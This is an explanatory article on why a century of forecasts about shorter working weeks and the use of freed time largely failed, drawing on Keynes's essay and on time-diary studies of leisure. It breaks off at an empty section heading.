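# Why forecasts of how people would use time freed by automation kept failing

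## What was forecast and what each forecast claimed

For about a century, economists, sociologists and futurists have forecast that machines would do so much of the work that most people would need to work for pay only a few hours a week. Many also asked what people would do with the rest of their time. Output has grown roughly as they expected, but the working week has shrunk much less than they forecast, and in the United States it has barely changed since about 1970. Writers still disagree about why, and the question has come back with forecasts that artificial intelligence will replace most paid work.

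### Keynes's essay of 1930

The best-known forecast is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. He first gave it as a talk in 1928, expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and published it that October, during a slump. He asked readers to look past the slump. He argued that the trouble was partly that people were finding ways to save labor faster than they could find new uses for it. He called this "technological unemployment" and thought it would pass.

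He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise between fourfold and eightfold over the following hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. Output reached his predicted range despite major wars and large population growth.

Keynes based his case for shorter hours on a distinction between two kinds of needs. People feel some needs, such as food and warmth, whatever their neighbors have. Other needs exist only because people want to stand above their neighbors, and he admitted that these might have no limit. But he expected the basic needs to be met fairly soon, after which people would prefer to put their energy into something other than earning.

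Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week because he thought people would need some work to be contented, so society should spread the remaining jobs thinly, in three-hour shifts. People usually misquote it as the amount of labor that production would still require, but The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* points out that he never estimated that amount. He was also vague about the date, saying that in a hundred years the economic problem would be solved or at least "within sight of solution." Fifteen years after making the forecast, he suggested a 35-hour week for the United States after the war in a letter to the poet T. S. Eliot, according to Angry Bear's *May Day*.

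Keynes's forecasts of a fifteen-hour week and an eightfold rise in living standards are also hard to reconcile. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts equates the fifteen-hour week with 780 hours a year, and puts the British working week of 1931 at 48.1 hours. For people to live eight times as well on 15 hours as on 48, output per hour would have to rise about 26-fold, or 3.3 percent a year for a century. Keynes estimated that technical efficiency was growing at somewhat over 1 percent a year, and he did not do this calculation. Perhaps he meant that people could live eight times as well if they kept their old hours.

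Keynes spent more of the essay on what leisure would do to people, and he thought of it "with dread." He believed evolution had shaped people for the struggle to subsist, and he feared a general nervous breakdown once that struggle ended. His evidence was the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and clean but had found nothing they liked better, and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed to use their leisure well. He was more hopeful about the longer run, because he expected people to learn with practice to use their freedom better than the rich of 1930 did.

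### Four claims in one forecast

A forecast of this kind contains four separate claims:

- **The output claim:** an hour of work will produce more.
- **The hours claim:** people will spend fewer hours in paid work.
- **The activity claim:** the freed hours, meaning hours no longer needed for paid work or chores, will go to particular pursuits.
- **The welfare claim:** people will be better off, or worse off, as a result.

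Any one of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. Output per hour can rise while hours stay the same, if people take the whole gain as more goods rather than more free time. Hours can fall for someone whose output has not risen, as when a factory closes. A worker with a free Friday may spend it on laundry instead of the violin, and someone who does take up the violin, as predicted, may still be unhappy.

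Keynes's record varies by claim. He was right about output. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that before the financial crisis of 2007–9, American output per person was heading for more than nine times its 1929 level by 2029, and that even after the crisis it was on course for eight times. Crafts puts British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level, and Holt (2024), in *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"*, reports a range of four to eight times across industrialized countries.

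On hours he was wrong, at least so far. The full-time American week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and Friedman's figures show it continuing down to just under 39 by 1970. In 2012 it was 38.5. Keynes had reason to expect a further fall, but he went well beyond the trend: another drop of 22 hours, the same as in the previous century, would have left a 25-hour week. (These figures describe a week on the job and leave out longer schooling and retirement.)

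He said little about what people would do with their free time, mentioning only small duties and routines and a cultivated "art of life." His claim about welfare is untested. No country has adopted a fifteen-hour week, so nobody can tell from this record whether one would cause a breakdown.

### Terms for testing the claims

Researchers test the claims about hours and activities mainly with **time diaries**, surveys in which people list everything they did over one day, with start and end times (for example, "7:10 to 7:40, drove to work"). This avoids asking people to guess how many hours they worked last week.

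**Paid work**, which economists call market work, is time spent working for pay or profit, such as a nurse's shift. **Home production** is unpaid work that a household could pay someone else to do, such as cooking or mopping the floor. **Leisure** is the time left after paid work, home production, schooling and personal care such as sleep. Every study counts watching a film as leisure, but some may exclude gardening or playing with a child, and this choice can change the result.

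Higher pay can lead people to work less or more. Suppose a nurse's wage doubles from $20 to $40 an hour. She may drop a shift because she can now earn her old weekly income in half the time. This is the **income effect**. But she may instead take an extra shift, because an eight-hour day off now costs her $320 in lost earnings rather than $160. This is the **substitution effect**. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. Anyone who forecasts that rising productivity will shorten the work week is assuming, usually without saying so, that the income effect will be larger.

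### Shorter weeks, from the 1930s to the 1960s

Many others besides Keynes forecast much shorter working hours. The economist Stuart Chase collected such figures in his 1934 book *The Economy of Abundance*, quoted by The Roots of Progress. The technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised a sixteen-hour week and $20,000 a year for every family, or about $400,000 in today's money. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour day. The designer Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans, each working 364 hours a year, could supply the country's basic needs. The playwright George Bernard Shaw also expected a two-hour day, by 1980, according to *The Elusive Search For 'Golden Age of Leisure'* in The Christian Science Monitor.

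Probably not all of these were predictions. Chase was arguing that capitalism wasted most of its capacity and that central planners could put it to use, and The Roots of Progress suggests that many of the numbers only illustrated, in hours of work, how much industry could produce. Fuller's figure, for example, covers bare necessities, so we can't infer from it how long he thought people would choose to work.

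After the war the forecasts relied more on recent trends. In July 1954 the magazine *Fortune* asked how soon the four-day week would come. It estimated that since 1929 American workers had taken about 60 percent of their productivity gains as income and 40 percent as leisure (reprinted in EconoSpeak's *Rates of Growth and the Four-Day Week*, 2015). Two years later Richard Nixon, running for reelection as vice president, offered voters the prospect of a four-day week and described it as a simple projection of recent gains, according to The Intercept (2023).

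Other forecasts gave dates. Angry Bear lists several, Gizmodo reproduces a November 1967 newspaper report, and *The Elusive Leisure Society* (2009), a literature review by the leisure scholar A. J. Veal, includes one more.

| Forecaster | Year | Hours per week | Target year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor economist cited in the *New York Times* | 1949 | 20, then 10 | 1990, then 2050 | Angry Bear |
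| A vocational educator | 1957 | 20 | 2000 | Angry Bear |
| Clyde Dankert | 1961 | 30 | 1980 | Angry Bear |
| Michael Dower (Britain) | 1965 | 30 | 2000 | Veal |
| Sebastian de Grazia, according to a newspaper | 1967 | 31, perhaps 21; then 26, perhaps 16 | 2000; then 2020 | Gizmodo |

The actual American workweek in 1980 was 38.5 hours. Dankert had already grown cautious by 1964, when he wrote that the leisure society was still quite some years away.

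In February 1966, Time magazine's *The Futurists* predicted that by 2000 machines would make everyone in the United States in effect independently wealthy, and that even nonworking families would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. It quoted one forecaster who expected that by 1984 people would spend a third of their lives in education, a third at work and a third enjoying the results.

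### Kahn and Wiener's year 2000

The most detailed forecast of the period is *The Year 2000* (1967), by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They started from a full-time American work year of about 2,000 hours. Extending the postwar trend gave 1,700 to 1,900 hours by 2000, but they set that figure aside. They thought Americans would probably start again to take more of their gains as free time, in which case hours might fall below 1,500 or even below 1,000. Veal notes that they gave no basis for this, and that it went against their own observation that Americans had taken very little of the postwar gain as leisure. *Fortune*'s 40 percent and Kahn and Wiener's "very little" can both be true if most of the fall in hours since 1929 came before the war ended, so a forecaster's choice of starting year mattered a good deal.

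In one of their scenarios, the "leisure-oriented society," people would work 1,100 hours a year, over 147 days of about seven and a half hours, and have 218 days off. The scenario was based on productivity growth of 3 percent a year, which would have raised output per hour by about 150 percent by 2000. Growth slowed to less than 2 percent a year from the 1970s. Veal puts the total gain at 85 percent and suggests that the shortfall may be why hours did not fall.

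That can only be part of the answer. With output per hour up 85 percent, an American working 1,100 hours a year would have produced slightly more than one working 2,000 hours in the mid-1960s. If pay had kept pace with output, which it did not for many workers, anyone content with a 1965 standard of living could have afforded to work the shorter year. At 3 percent growth, the same 1,100 hours would have brought a raise of more than a third. Slow growth eliminated that raise, so people would have had to want the free time enough to give up all the new goods.

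Kahn and Wiener were unusual in predicting what people would actually do with their time, and they did so class by class. The lower middle class would take second jobs and otherwise provide a huge market for sports, fads and mass entertainment, with successors to the bowling alley and the outboard motor everywhere. They expected this group to vulgarize culture and to turn politically against the nonworking poor it had to support. The upper middle class would live like the landed gentry of an earlier century, with travel, education, expensive houses and lavish parties. The very rich would buy protection from the general confusion, and some would feel a duty to serve. The young might be self-indulgent or alienated. Yet Kahn and Wiener also imagined 70 or 80 percent of people becoming "gentlemen" who gave serious attention to sports, chess, music, languages and philosophy, and they thought such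 a society could be stable.

In 1971, the French sociologist of leisure Joffre Dumazedier called these projections too linear and too optimistic. Kahn dropped the leisure-oriented society from his next book of long-range forecasts, published in 1976, without explaining why.

### Gabor's Age of Leisure

The physicist Dennis Gabor was more certain than Kahn and Wiener that people would gain free time, and more afraid of it. In *Inventing the Future*, which Veal dates to 1964, he named three dangers to civilization: nuclear war, overpopulation and the Age of Leisure. He thought people would know what to do about the first two, but were unprepared for a world in which a small minority could keep everyone else in idle luxury. He expected the West and the Soviet Union to reach that point within one generation.

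Gabor also argued that technology was ready for the Age of Leisure, but that society was holding it off through arms spending, material waste and jobs that expand to fill the time available. This makes his claim about working hours hard to test, because he could attribute any failure of hours to fall to society's resistance. Readers can check only his deadline of one generation, which passed without the Age of Leisure arriving.

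He had few suggestions for what people should do. He thought time with children would not fill the days, and he was unimpressed by hobbies that imitate work. He hoped schools could raise people with something of Mozart's temperament, who would create out of happiness instead of suffering.

### The forecasts of the 1980s

Such forecasts returned as unemployment rose. British unemployment was 5.1 percent in 1976, passed 10 percent in 1981 and peaked at 11.5 percent in 1986. Forecasters in the 1960s had expected prosperity to shorten everybody's working week, but now they expected microelectronics to leave too few jobs and asked how to share them. In *The Collapse of Work* (1979), the British trade unionists Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman argued that for decades booms and high investment would cause unemployment as much as slumps would.

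Veal reports several schemes for spreading work among more people. Tom Stonier proposed in 1983 to cut the British working week by a tenth every five years, from 36 hours in 1985 to 26 in 2000 and 21 in 2010. Charles Handy discussed halving the hours in a working life from 100,000 to 50,000, though he dismissed the idea of a majority living at leisure as "hopelessly unrealistic." The French writer André Gorz wanted workers to put in fewer hours for employers and do more for themselves. The Australian politician Barry Jones feared a reversal of the social order, in which a skilled elite would work hard while the unskilled were idle against their will.

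The shortage of jobs did not last, at least in Australia, where Veal checked. The Australian consultant Phillip Ruthven predicted in 1983 that new industries could not fully employ the extra three million people who would want work by the end of the century, but Australian employment rose from 6.3 million in 1983 to 9.6 million in 2000.

### Who predicted a leisure society?

Later writers often say that experts of the 1950s and 1960s promised a leisure society, meaning one in which leisure takes the central place that work used to have. Veal found that these writers often cited nobody, or cited authors who had written something else. Only three of the 70 contributions he reviewed predicted such a society outright: those by Alfred Lloyd in 1922, the journalist David Dempsey in 1958, and Gabor. Kahn and Wiener came close. Dempsey doubted that the leisure gains people were already celebrating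 were real.

Worry about leisure was far more common. Six of the 11 works from the 1920s and 1930s treated leisure as an existing moral or social problem, including an early warning about commercial amusement. Four speculated about a future with much more free time, and three of those doubted that people were ready for it. Of the 21 works from the 1980s onward, none predicted a leisure society and seven rejected the idea. Dumazedier wrote that a leisure civilization was "not a golden age starting tomorrow," and his French title had a question mark that the English edition dropped. Later authors nevertheless credit him with announcing a leisure society. De Grazia, the source of the newspaper's 21-hour week, had argued in 1962 that the gains in free time since the 1850s were "largely myth."

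*The Overworked American* (1991), by the economist Juliet Schor, repeated an old estimate that Americans could by then have a twenty-hour week, a six-month work year or retirement at 38. Schor's source was a magazine article. In 1989 *Time* had attributed nearly the same figures to 1967 testimony before a Senate subcommittee, without naming the witness, and Veal could not find that testimony. *Time*'s figures exactly match a table that the Duke University economist Juanita Kreps submitted in 1967, printed in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Retirement and the Individual*.

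Kreps worked out two extremes. If Americans kept their hours and took all growth as goods, output per person would rise by more than 80 percent by 1985. If they held output per person at its 1965 level and took all growth as free time, they could work 22 hours a week, or 27 weeks a year, or retire at 38. The free-time extreme is one of the most quoted examples of a failed forecast, but in the same document Kreps told the senators that the 22-hour week and retirement at 38 were not likely, and that taking all growth as goods was not probable either. Her middle case, an illustration in which a third of the growth went to leisure, included a 37½-hour week in 1980. The actual figure, by Friedman's count, was 38.5 hours.

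This narrows the charge that "the forecasters" were wrong but does not dismiss it. Veal's test is strict, since an author had to predict a whole society built around leisure, and he looked mainly at books and scholarly papers. Readers of *Time* and voters listening to Nixon did hear confident promises. More importantly, Veal found that nearly everyone, including the worriers, wrongly expected working hours to keep falling. A few dissented: de Grazia, the *Fortune* writer Gilbert Burck, who foresaw the growth of service jobs, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who thought industry would keep people wanting goods.

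Many forecasters expected boredom and disorder, but the large cut in hours that was supposed to cause these never came, so their claims about welfare were never tested. There are far fewer claims about activities to judge right or wrong, because most authors wrote about how people ought to spend their free time or how they feared people might spend it. Kahn and Wiener were almost alone in predicting what different groups would do with it.

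## The view that the free time did arrive

Most of the forecasts were about the length of the working week, the measure on which they look least accurate. But since 1930 people in rich countries have also started work later in life, lived longer and retired earlier, and women have cut their housework by many hours a week. A few economists have added up these hours, and on some of their counts the forecasts look much more accurate.

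### A lifetime count for British men

*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) first counts free time by the week. A man who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week. With the average British job, he had 63.9 of them free in 1931 and 76.6 in 2011, a gain of only 20 percent. A fifteen-hour week would have given him 97, a gain of 52 percent.

Crafts then does the same calculation for a whole life. He takes a man of 20 and asks how many more years he can expect to live, how many of those he will spend retired, and how many hours a year he will work before retiring. Multiplying the working years by the annual hours gives lifetime paid work. The rest of the man's waking hours, counted at 5,844 a year, are time outside paid work.

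| Man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left to live | 47.1 | 59.4 |
| Of which retired | 4.7 | 16.4 |
| Hours of paid work a year | 2,500 | 1,840 |
| Lifetime hours of paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 |
| Lifetime waking hours outside paid work | 169,152 | 267,959 |

The last row rises by 58 percent. Keynes made no forecast for a whole lifetime, so Crafts constructs one by assuming a fifteen-hour week, universal retirement at 65, and the highest life expectancy that experts in the 1930s thought possible. This gives a rise of 53 percent, so British men ended up with more time outside paid work than Keynes would probably have predicted.

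This is the best case for the forecasts, but it somewhat overstates the gain in free time, because time outside paid work includes unpaid work at home, which grew a great deal for men as their wives took jobs. Crafts estimates that **lifetime leisure**, the hours of leisure a person can expect over a whole life, rose by 42 percent, against the 56.5 percent that Keynes might have expected. The 42 percent is partly a guess, because Crafts has no diaries for British men in 1931 and assumes that they did half as much housework as in 1971. Other assumptions give figures from 37 to 48 percent.

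Most of the gain also comes from living longer. If men in 2011 had kept their actual working hours and retirement habits but died at 1931 rates, Crafts's method would give a rise of about 20 percent instead of 58. A man may well prefer the free time from a longer life to a shorter week, but the forecasters were predicting that machines would reduce his working hours.

The figures also show what a man could expect if death and retirement rates stayed as they were when he was 20. Those rates later improved, so a man who was 20 in 1931 could in fact expect 9.8 years of retirement rather than 4.7. This reduces the gain in retirement from almost twelve years to eight.

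Retirement accounts for 69 percent of the extra time. Before retirement, time outside paid work rose by 21 percent, and more than half of that increase came from vacations, which grew from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8. Diaries show that British men aged 20 to 59 had about 35 minutes less leisure a day in 2014 than in 1974, because their housework and sleep rose by more than their paid work fell.

### Why a long retirement keeps the week long

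Crafts thinks long retirements help explain the long working week, because people have to pay for retirement while they work. If a man whose pension will be two-thirds of his final salary from age 65 goes half-time at 55, he loses half his pay for ten years, or five years' salary. His pension also halves, so he loses a third of his full-time salary every year from 65 until he dies. That costs him another 3.8 years' salary at the life expectancy of 1931, and 6 at that of 2011. The total cost of going half-time has risen from under nine years' salary to eleven, only because he will live longer.

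Crafts does not estimate how many hours a week this adds, but by a rough calculation it is probably not many. Ignoring interest, a man who wants to spend evenly over his life must save about a tenth of his pay to cover 4.7 years of retirement out of 47, and a bit more than a quarter to cover 16.4 out of 59. That increase would lengthen a fifteen-hour week to about nineteen hours. The average British man in 2011 worked about 35, so most of the gap needs another explanation.

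### Six to nine more hours a week

The American economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst argued in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007) that people had gained leisure during their working years. They found that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for American men and 4 to 8 for women. Many economists had concluded that leisure had not changed, because paid hours per adult had barely changed over the period.

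They had overlooked home production. Men did less paid work, and women did more but cut their home production by about 11 hours a week, which more than offset the increase. Aguiar and Hurst compare the gain in free time to an extra five to ten weeks of vacation a year. Eight hours a week is one working day, so on this reading Americans did get something like the extra day off that Nixon had offered them in 1956, though it was spread across the week.

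They linked five national diary surveys and weighted them to keep the mix of age, education, sex and parenthood constant. They used four definitions of leisure. The narrowest covers entertainment, socializing, sport, relaxation, gardening and pets. The second adds sleep, meals and personal care, and the third adds child care. The broadest counts everything except paid work and home production.

### Lunch, leaves and toddlers

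The economist Valerie Ramey re-examined the same surveys in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (2007) and argued that much of the gain in leisure came from changes in how the surveys sorted activities.

The largest problem was the inconsistent counting of lunch breaks. The surveys of 1965, 1975 and 1985 had a separate category for meals and coffee breaks at work, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as work. The 2003 survey put lunch breaks under "eating and drinking," which three of their four definitions treat as leisure. Someone who took the same lunch break in 1965 and 2003 would therefore seem to have gained free time. Meals and coffee breaks at work averaged 2.3 hours a week per adult in 1965. When Ramey took them out of work in every year, the fall in paid work between 1965 and 2003 shrank from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2.

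Yard work caused a smaller error of the same kind. Until 1993, surveys counted raking leaves and cleaning the pool as home maintenance. The 2003 survey combined them with gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure. Recorded time spent on "garden and pets" then rose from 0.6 to 1.7 hours a week in ten years, while home and car maintenance fell by 0.7 hours.

Ramey's other objection was that some of these activities are not leisure in any year. She used two tests. One was the standard definition of home production, as work that a household could hire out, which goes back to the economist Margaret Reid in 1934. The other is enjoyment. In 1985 the American survey asked people to rate activities from 0 to 10, and these are some of the averages:

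| Activity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Playing sports | 9.2 |
| Playing with children | 8.8 |
| Talking or reading to children | 8.6 |
| Work break | 8.2 |
| Lunch break | 7.9 |
| Baby care | 7.2 |
| Gardening | 7.1 |
| **Paid work** | **7.0** |
| Cooking | 6.6 |
| Other child care, helping adults | 6.4 |
| Pet care | 6.0 |
| Housework | 5.8 |
| Yard work | 5.0 |
| Laundry | 4.8 |
| Taking the car for repair | 4.6 |

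Nobody counts paid work as leisure, so Ramey thought it odd to count things that people like less. She moved routine child care, care of other adults, and the whole garden and pets category out of leisure. She kept playing with children and reading to them, and she counted breaks at work as leisure in every year. The gains then look like this:

| Definition of leisure | Men: original | Men: corrected | Women: original | Women: corrected |
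|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, socializing, sport, garden and pets | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| The above plus sleep, meals and personal care | 6.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| The above plus child care | 8.3 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| All time except paid work and home production | 8.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 4.9 |

(Hours a week, 1965 to 2003.)

So the gain is 1 to 4 hours for men and 3 to 5 for women. The correction for lunch is more secure than the one for care, because it fixes a plain inconsistency, while whether feeding a toddler counts as leisure is a matter of judgment. On the broadest definition, with men and women together, Ramey cuts the gain from 8.3 hours to 4.0. Lunch accounts for 2.3 hours of that cut, and the care of children and adults accounts for the rest. Someone who accepts the lunch correction but counts that care as leisure is left with a gain of about six hours.

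The enjoyment scale does not quite settle this. Baby care and gardening both score slightly above paid work, and Ramey excluded them partly because some surveys grouped them with less pleasant chores. The child care data are also shaky. The 1993 survey probably recorded too little child care, and the 2003 survey recorded so much more that the cause was under investigation, according to the archive's documentation.

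The two sides' estimates later moved closer together. Aguiar and Hurst (2009), in *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, put the average gain since the mid-1960s at about four hours a week, the top of Ramey's range for men and women combined. In a working paper of the same title, they found that almost all of this gain came before 1985. Working-age Americans probably did gain a few hours a week, but the increase had largely stopped twenty years before the surveys ended.

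### The whole century, by age

Starting in 1965 leaves out most of the twentieth century. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) used censuses, labor statistics, school records and early diary studies to estimate how Americans spent their time from 1900 to 2005. They found that the average worker's week fell by almost 16 hours, from 53 to under 38. But paid work per person of working age fell by only 5 to 6 hours a week, because a larger share of people had jobs by the end of the period, mainly as a result of women taking paid work.

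Nearly all of that fall came at the two ends of working life:

| Age | Paid work | School | Home production | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 20.7 → 2.9 | 6.3 → 24.0 | 12.3 → 7.5 | 49.0 → 54.0 |
| 18–24 | 29.4 → 20.9 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 20.1 → 16.5 | 37.6 → 42.6 |
| 25–54 | 29.6 → 31.3 | – | 26.0 → 24.3 | 32.5 → 32.2 |
| 55–64 | 26.8 → 23.1 | – | 24.2 → 24.1 | 37.4 → 41.5 |
| 65 and over | 19.3 → 4.2 | – | 21.8 → 24.7 | 47.9 → 61.7 |

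(Average hours a week per person, 1900 → 2005, including people without jobs. The rest of the week is personal care and commuting.)

Teenagers did about 18 fewer hours of paid work and spent about 18 more on school. These hours were freed in the sense that families no longer needed the labor, but few people would call homework leisure. Homework scores 5.3 on the 1985 scale. The forecaster who told *Time* in 1966 that people would soon spend a third of their lives in education was at least right about the direction.

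For people over 65, the freed hours did become leisure, which rose by 14 hours a week. Some of that increase might be time spent ill, but Ramey and Francis calculate that changes in sickness would alter the trend by at most two hours a week.

Among people aged 25 to 54, men's and women's hours of paid work and housework became more similar. Men's paid work fell from 49 hours a week to 37, while women's rose from 8 to 26. Men's housework rose from 4 hours to 17, while women's fell from 50 to 31. The forecasters mostly had this age group in mind, and its leisure grew by almost five hours up to 1980 but then fell back to its 1900 level.

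The early figures are uncertain. There are no time-use studies of people over 65 before 1975, and none of teenagers who were neither at school nor employed. Ramey and Francis estimate that leisure rose by 3.7 hours a week across everyone aged 14 and over. If they push all their doubtful assumptions one way, their estimate of leisure in the early 1900s falls by three hours, and if they push them the other way, it rises by at least two. The true gain could therefore be anywhere from less than two hours to almost seven, which is still far smaller than Keynes expected.

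### Why the counts disagree

A single set of American data can make the forecasts look good or bad:

| What is counted | Change |
|---|---|
| Paid hours per worker, 1900–2005 | down almost 16 a week |
| Paid hours per person of working age, 1900–2005 | down 5 to 6 a week |
| Leisure per person aged 14 and over, 1900–2005 | up about 4 a week |
| Leisure per person aged 25 to 54, 1900–2005 | no change |
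| Lifetime leisure, people born in 2000 against 1890 | up 49 percent |
| Share of life after 14 spent in leisure, same people | up from 24 to 26 percent |

Average hours per worker leave out people without jobs. Suppose a husband works 50 hours a week and his wife has no paid job, and a generation later a similar couple each work 35 hours. Hours per worker have fallen by 15, while hours per person have risen by 10. Whether the second couple have less leisure also depends on how much housework each couple does. Neither figure includes housework, so leisure has to be measured directly, using time diaries.

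A lifetime count of leisure includes the years added by longer lives. In Ramey and Francis's figures, lifetime leisure rose by almost half, but almost all of the increase came from people living longer, and time spent on everything else grew nearly as fast. Crafts's optimistic result is therefore compatible with the less encouraging weekly figures.

Leisure per person seems the fairest measure for testing the forecasts about hours. Hours per worker make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because women took on some of the work that men gave up. Lifetime hours do the same, because they count extra years of life, while the forecasts were about how people would divide their week. Measured by leisure per person, some free time did arrive, but most of it went to older people.

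### Who got the leisure

The American economists agree that the averages also hide a growing leisure gap between people with more and less education. In 1965 the groups had similar amounts of leisure. By 2003, on Ramey's corrected figures, men who had not finished high school had gained 7 hours a week, while male college graduates had lost 4. Among women, those who had not finished high school had gained 6 hours, while college graduates had lost almost 2. Falling employment among less educated men accounts for only part of the difference.

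Over time, higher incomes seem to have brought more leisure, but at any one moment in recent decades, the people with the highest incomes have had the least. Aguiar and Hurst point out that this complicates the usual explanation of shorter hours, which is that people choose to work less as their incomes rise.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Gimenez-Nadal and Sevilla-Sanz (2011), in *Trends in Time Allocation*, found a widespread shift of leisure toward less educated adults across seven industrialized countries since the 1970s. Gershuny and Fisher (2014), in *Post-industrious society*, used diaries from 16 countries and found that the best-educated men did the least paid work in the 1960s, but by the early 2000s they did the most in every group of countries except the Nordic one. Rich men once lived on rents and dividends, which they received without working, while surgeons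 and lawyers have to work for their income.

Britain fits this pattern less well. By Crafts's figures, men with little education did slightly less paid work in 2014 than highly educated men, but they did much more housework and had 36 minutes less leisure a day. They also die younger. At 20, a man with no qualifications can expect 5.5 fewer years of retirement than one with a degree, and about 40,000 fewer hours of leisure over his life.

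### Evidence from other countries

Working time fell in much of Europe after 1960, until the decline ended in the 1980s. Gershuny and Fisher estimate that men's paid work dropped by around 100 minutes a day, averaged over the whole week, partly because Saturday stopped being a working day.

Gershuny (2018), in *Gender Symmetry, Gender Convergence and Historical Work-time Invariance in 24 countries*, combined 81 diary surveys of people aged 20 to 59, conducted from 1961 to 2015. In most of the countries studied, paid and unpaid work together have stayed at about eight hours a day, weekends included, for four decades. Men and women do about the same total. In the richest countries, leisure has leveled off at around 350 minutes a day. Misreporting is unlikely to explain these results, because when researchers compared 130 days of diaries with pictures from wearable cameras, the average times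 matched closely.

In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) assembled labor surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's people. They found no sign that adults aged 20 to 59 do less paid work on average as countries grow richer, since women's hours rise as men's fall. Gethin and Saez call the idea that growth shortens work "entirely wrong." Counting people without jobs, Americans in this age group averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average about the same now.

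That goes a little too far. The surveys Gethin and Saez use leave out housework and child care, so they cannot show whether leisure rose. Gethin and Saez also find that the young and the old work much less in rich countries. They attribute this to schools and pensions rather than income, because income no longer predicts hours at those ages once they control for schooling and pension coverage. But a country has to be fairly rich before it can keep its teenagers in school and support its old people for fifteen or twenty years. If growth shortens working lives by paying for schools and pensions, controlling for them hides that effect.

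### What would settle it

Some of the dispute is about data that researchers could still improve. They could code whatever survives of the original American diaries under a single set of rules, so that lunch falls in the same category every year. They could also have people rate their enjoyment of each activity on the day they do it, and repeat the survey every decade. The ratings would show whether an hour of child care today is closer to play or to laundry. The American survey and several European ones have already collected such ratings.

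The lifetime counts need the most improvement. Crafts covers only men, and according to the Resolution Foundation's *The time of your life* (2020), falling average hours alone give a very male picture of Britain, because women's paid hours have risen. A better count would follow men and women born in the same year through paid work, housework and retirement, and would separate healthy years from sick ones. It is too late to do this for 1900, because nobody can now survey people who were retired then about how they spent their time.

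Even perfect time-use diaries would not show whether a free year at 70 makes up for the free Fridays a worker never got at 40. A survey could come closer to an answer by asking 40-year-olds how many years of retirement they would give up for a four-day week.

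## The view that people chose goods, and the view that they had no choice

Americans aged 25 to 54 had no more leisure in 2005 than people of that age had in 1900, although an hour of their work produced far more. Most economists attribute this to workers' preferences, arguing that workers could have taken the gains as free time but took most of them as goods. Critics answer that employers rarely offered the free time, so workers had no choice. The two sides should disagree about what workers would do if an employer offered them a shorter week at proportionally lower pay, and researchers have asked workers in several countries that question.

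### A model of hours and wages

Economists often weigh the income effect, which shortens hours as pay rises, against the substitution effect, which lengthens them, with a model that Thomas MaCurdy published in 1981. In its simplest form, a worker earns a wage w, works h hours and spends everything, so consumption c is w × h. The worker's satisfaction is the pleasure of spending minus the burden of working:

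c^(1 − σ) / (1 − σ) − h^(1 + 1/φ) / (1 + 1/φ)

The parameter σ (sigma) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If someone's spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when σ is 1 and a quarter as much when σ is 2. φ (phi) measures how easily people put up with longer hours. The fiftieth hour of the week is only a little worse than the tenth when φ is high, and much worse when φ is low.

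Workers who can choose their hours keep adding them until one more is no longer worth it. An extra hour brings in w dollars, each worth c^(−σ), and costs h^(1/φ) in effort. Setting these equal and replacing c with w × h gives the hours the worker prefers, apart from a constant:

h = w^[(1 − σ) / (σ + 1/φ)]

Whether hours rise or fall depends only on σ. Suppose the wage doubles. If σ is 1, each hour earns twice as many dollars and each dollar is worth half as much, so the worker has no reason to change. Above 1, dollars lose value faster than the wage grows, and hours fall. Below 1, hours rise. The other parameter, φ, affects only the size of the change. Starting from the American week of 47 hours in 1930, and with φ set to 1, the formula gives these weeks:

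| σ | Hours if the wage rises 8-fold | Hours if the wage rises 25-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 59 | 67 |
| 1 | 47 | 47 |
| 1.23 | 38 | 34 |
| 2.1 | 22 | 15 |

The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt considers it one of the great mysteries of our time that American working hours stopped falling. Ramey (2013), reviewing Hunnicutt's book *Free Time*, replied that economists see no mystery, because higher productivity can either raise or lower hours. She is right about the theory, but since the model can fit rising, flat or falling hours, it can't explain any of these outcomes until someone measures σ.

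### What Keynes's forecast required

Keynes's forecasts of living standards and hours together belong in the bottom right corner of the table. For both to come true, output per hour would have to rise about 25-fold from the time of the 47-hour American week (8 × 47/15), or 3.3 percent a year.

Actual growth has been much slower. If output per person reaches eight times its 1929 level by 2029, as Friedman expected, and the week stays at 38.5 hours, output per hour will have risen roughly tenfold, or 2.3 percent a year. On a 15-hour week, that would give Americans about three times the output of 1929, which is less than the fourfold gain at the bottom of Keynes's range. So Americans could not have had both the 15-hour week and the gain in output he promised, but as a country they could have had the shorter week with three times the goods instead of a 38.5-hour week with eight times.

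This sum leaves several things out. A larger share of people now have jobs, which makes Keynes's target easier to reach. If 48 people in every 100 work instead of 40, the required 25-fold rise shrinks to 21-fold. By the same reasoning, actual output per hour has risen less than tenfold. The target is harder to reach because some output never goes to households. Friedman points out that replacing worn-out equipment took just under 10 percent of American output in 1929 and just under 16 percent in 2013, and that military spending took another 4 percent. The sum also holds only if people produce as much per hour in a long week as in a short one, and tired workers may well produce less.

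### How strong the income effect is

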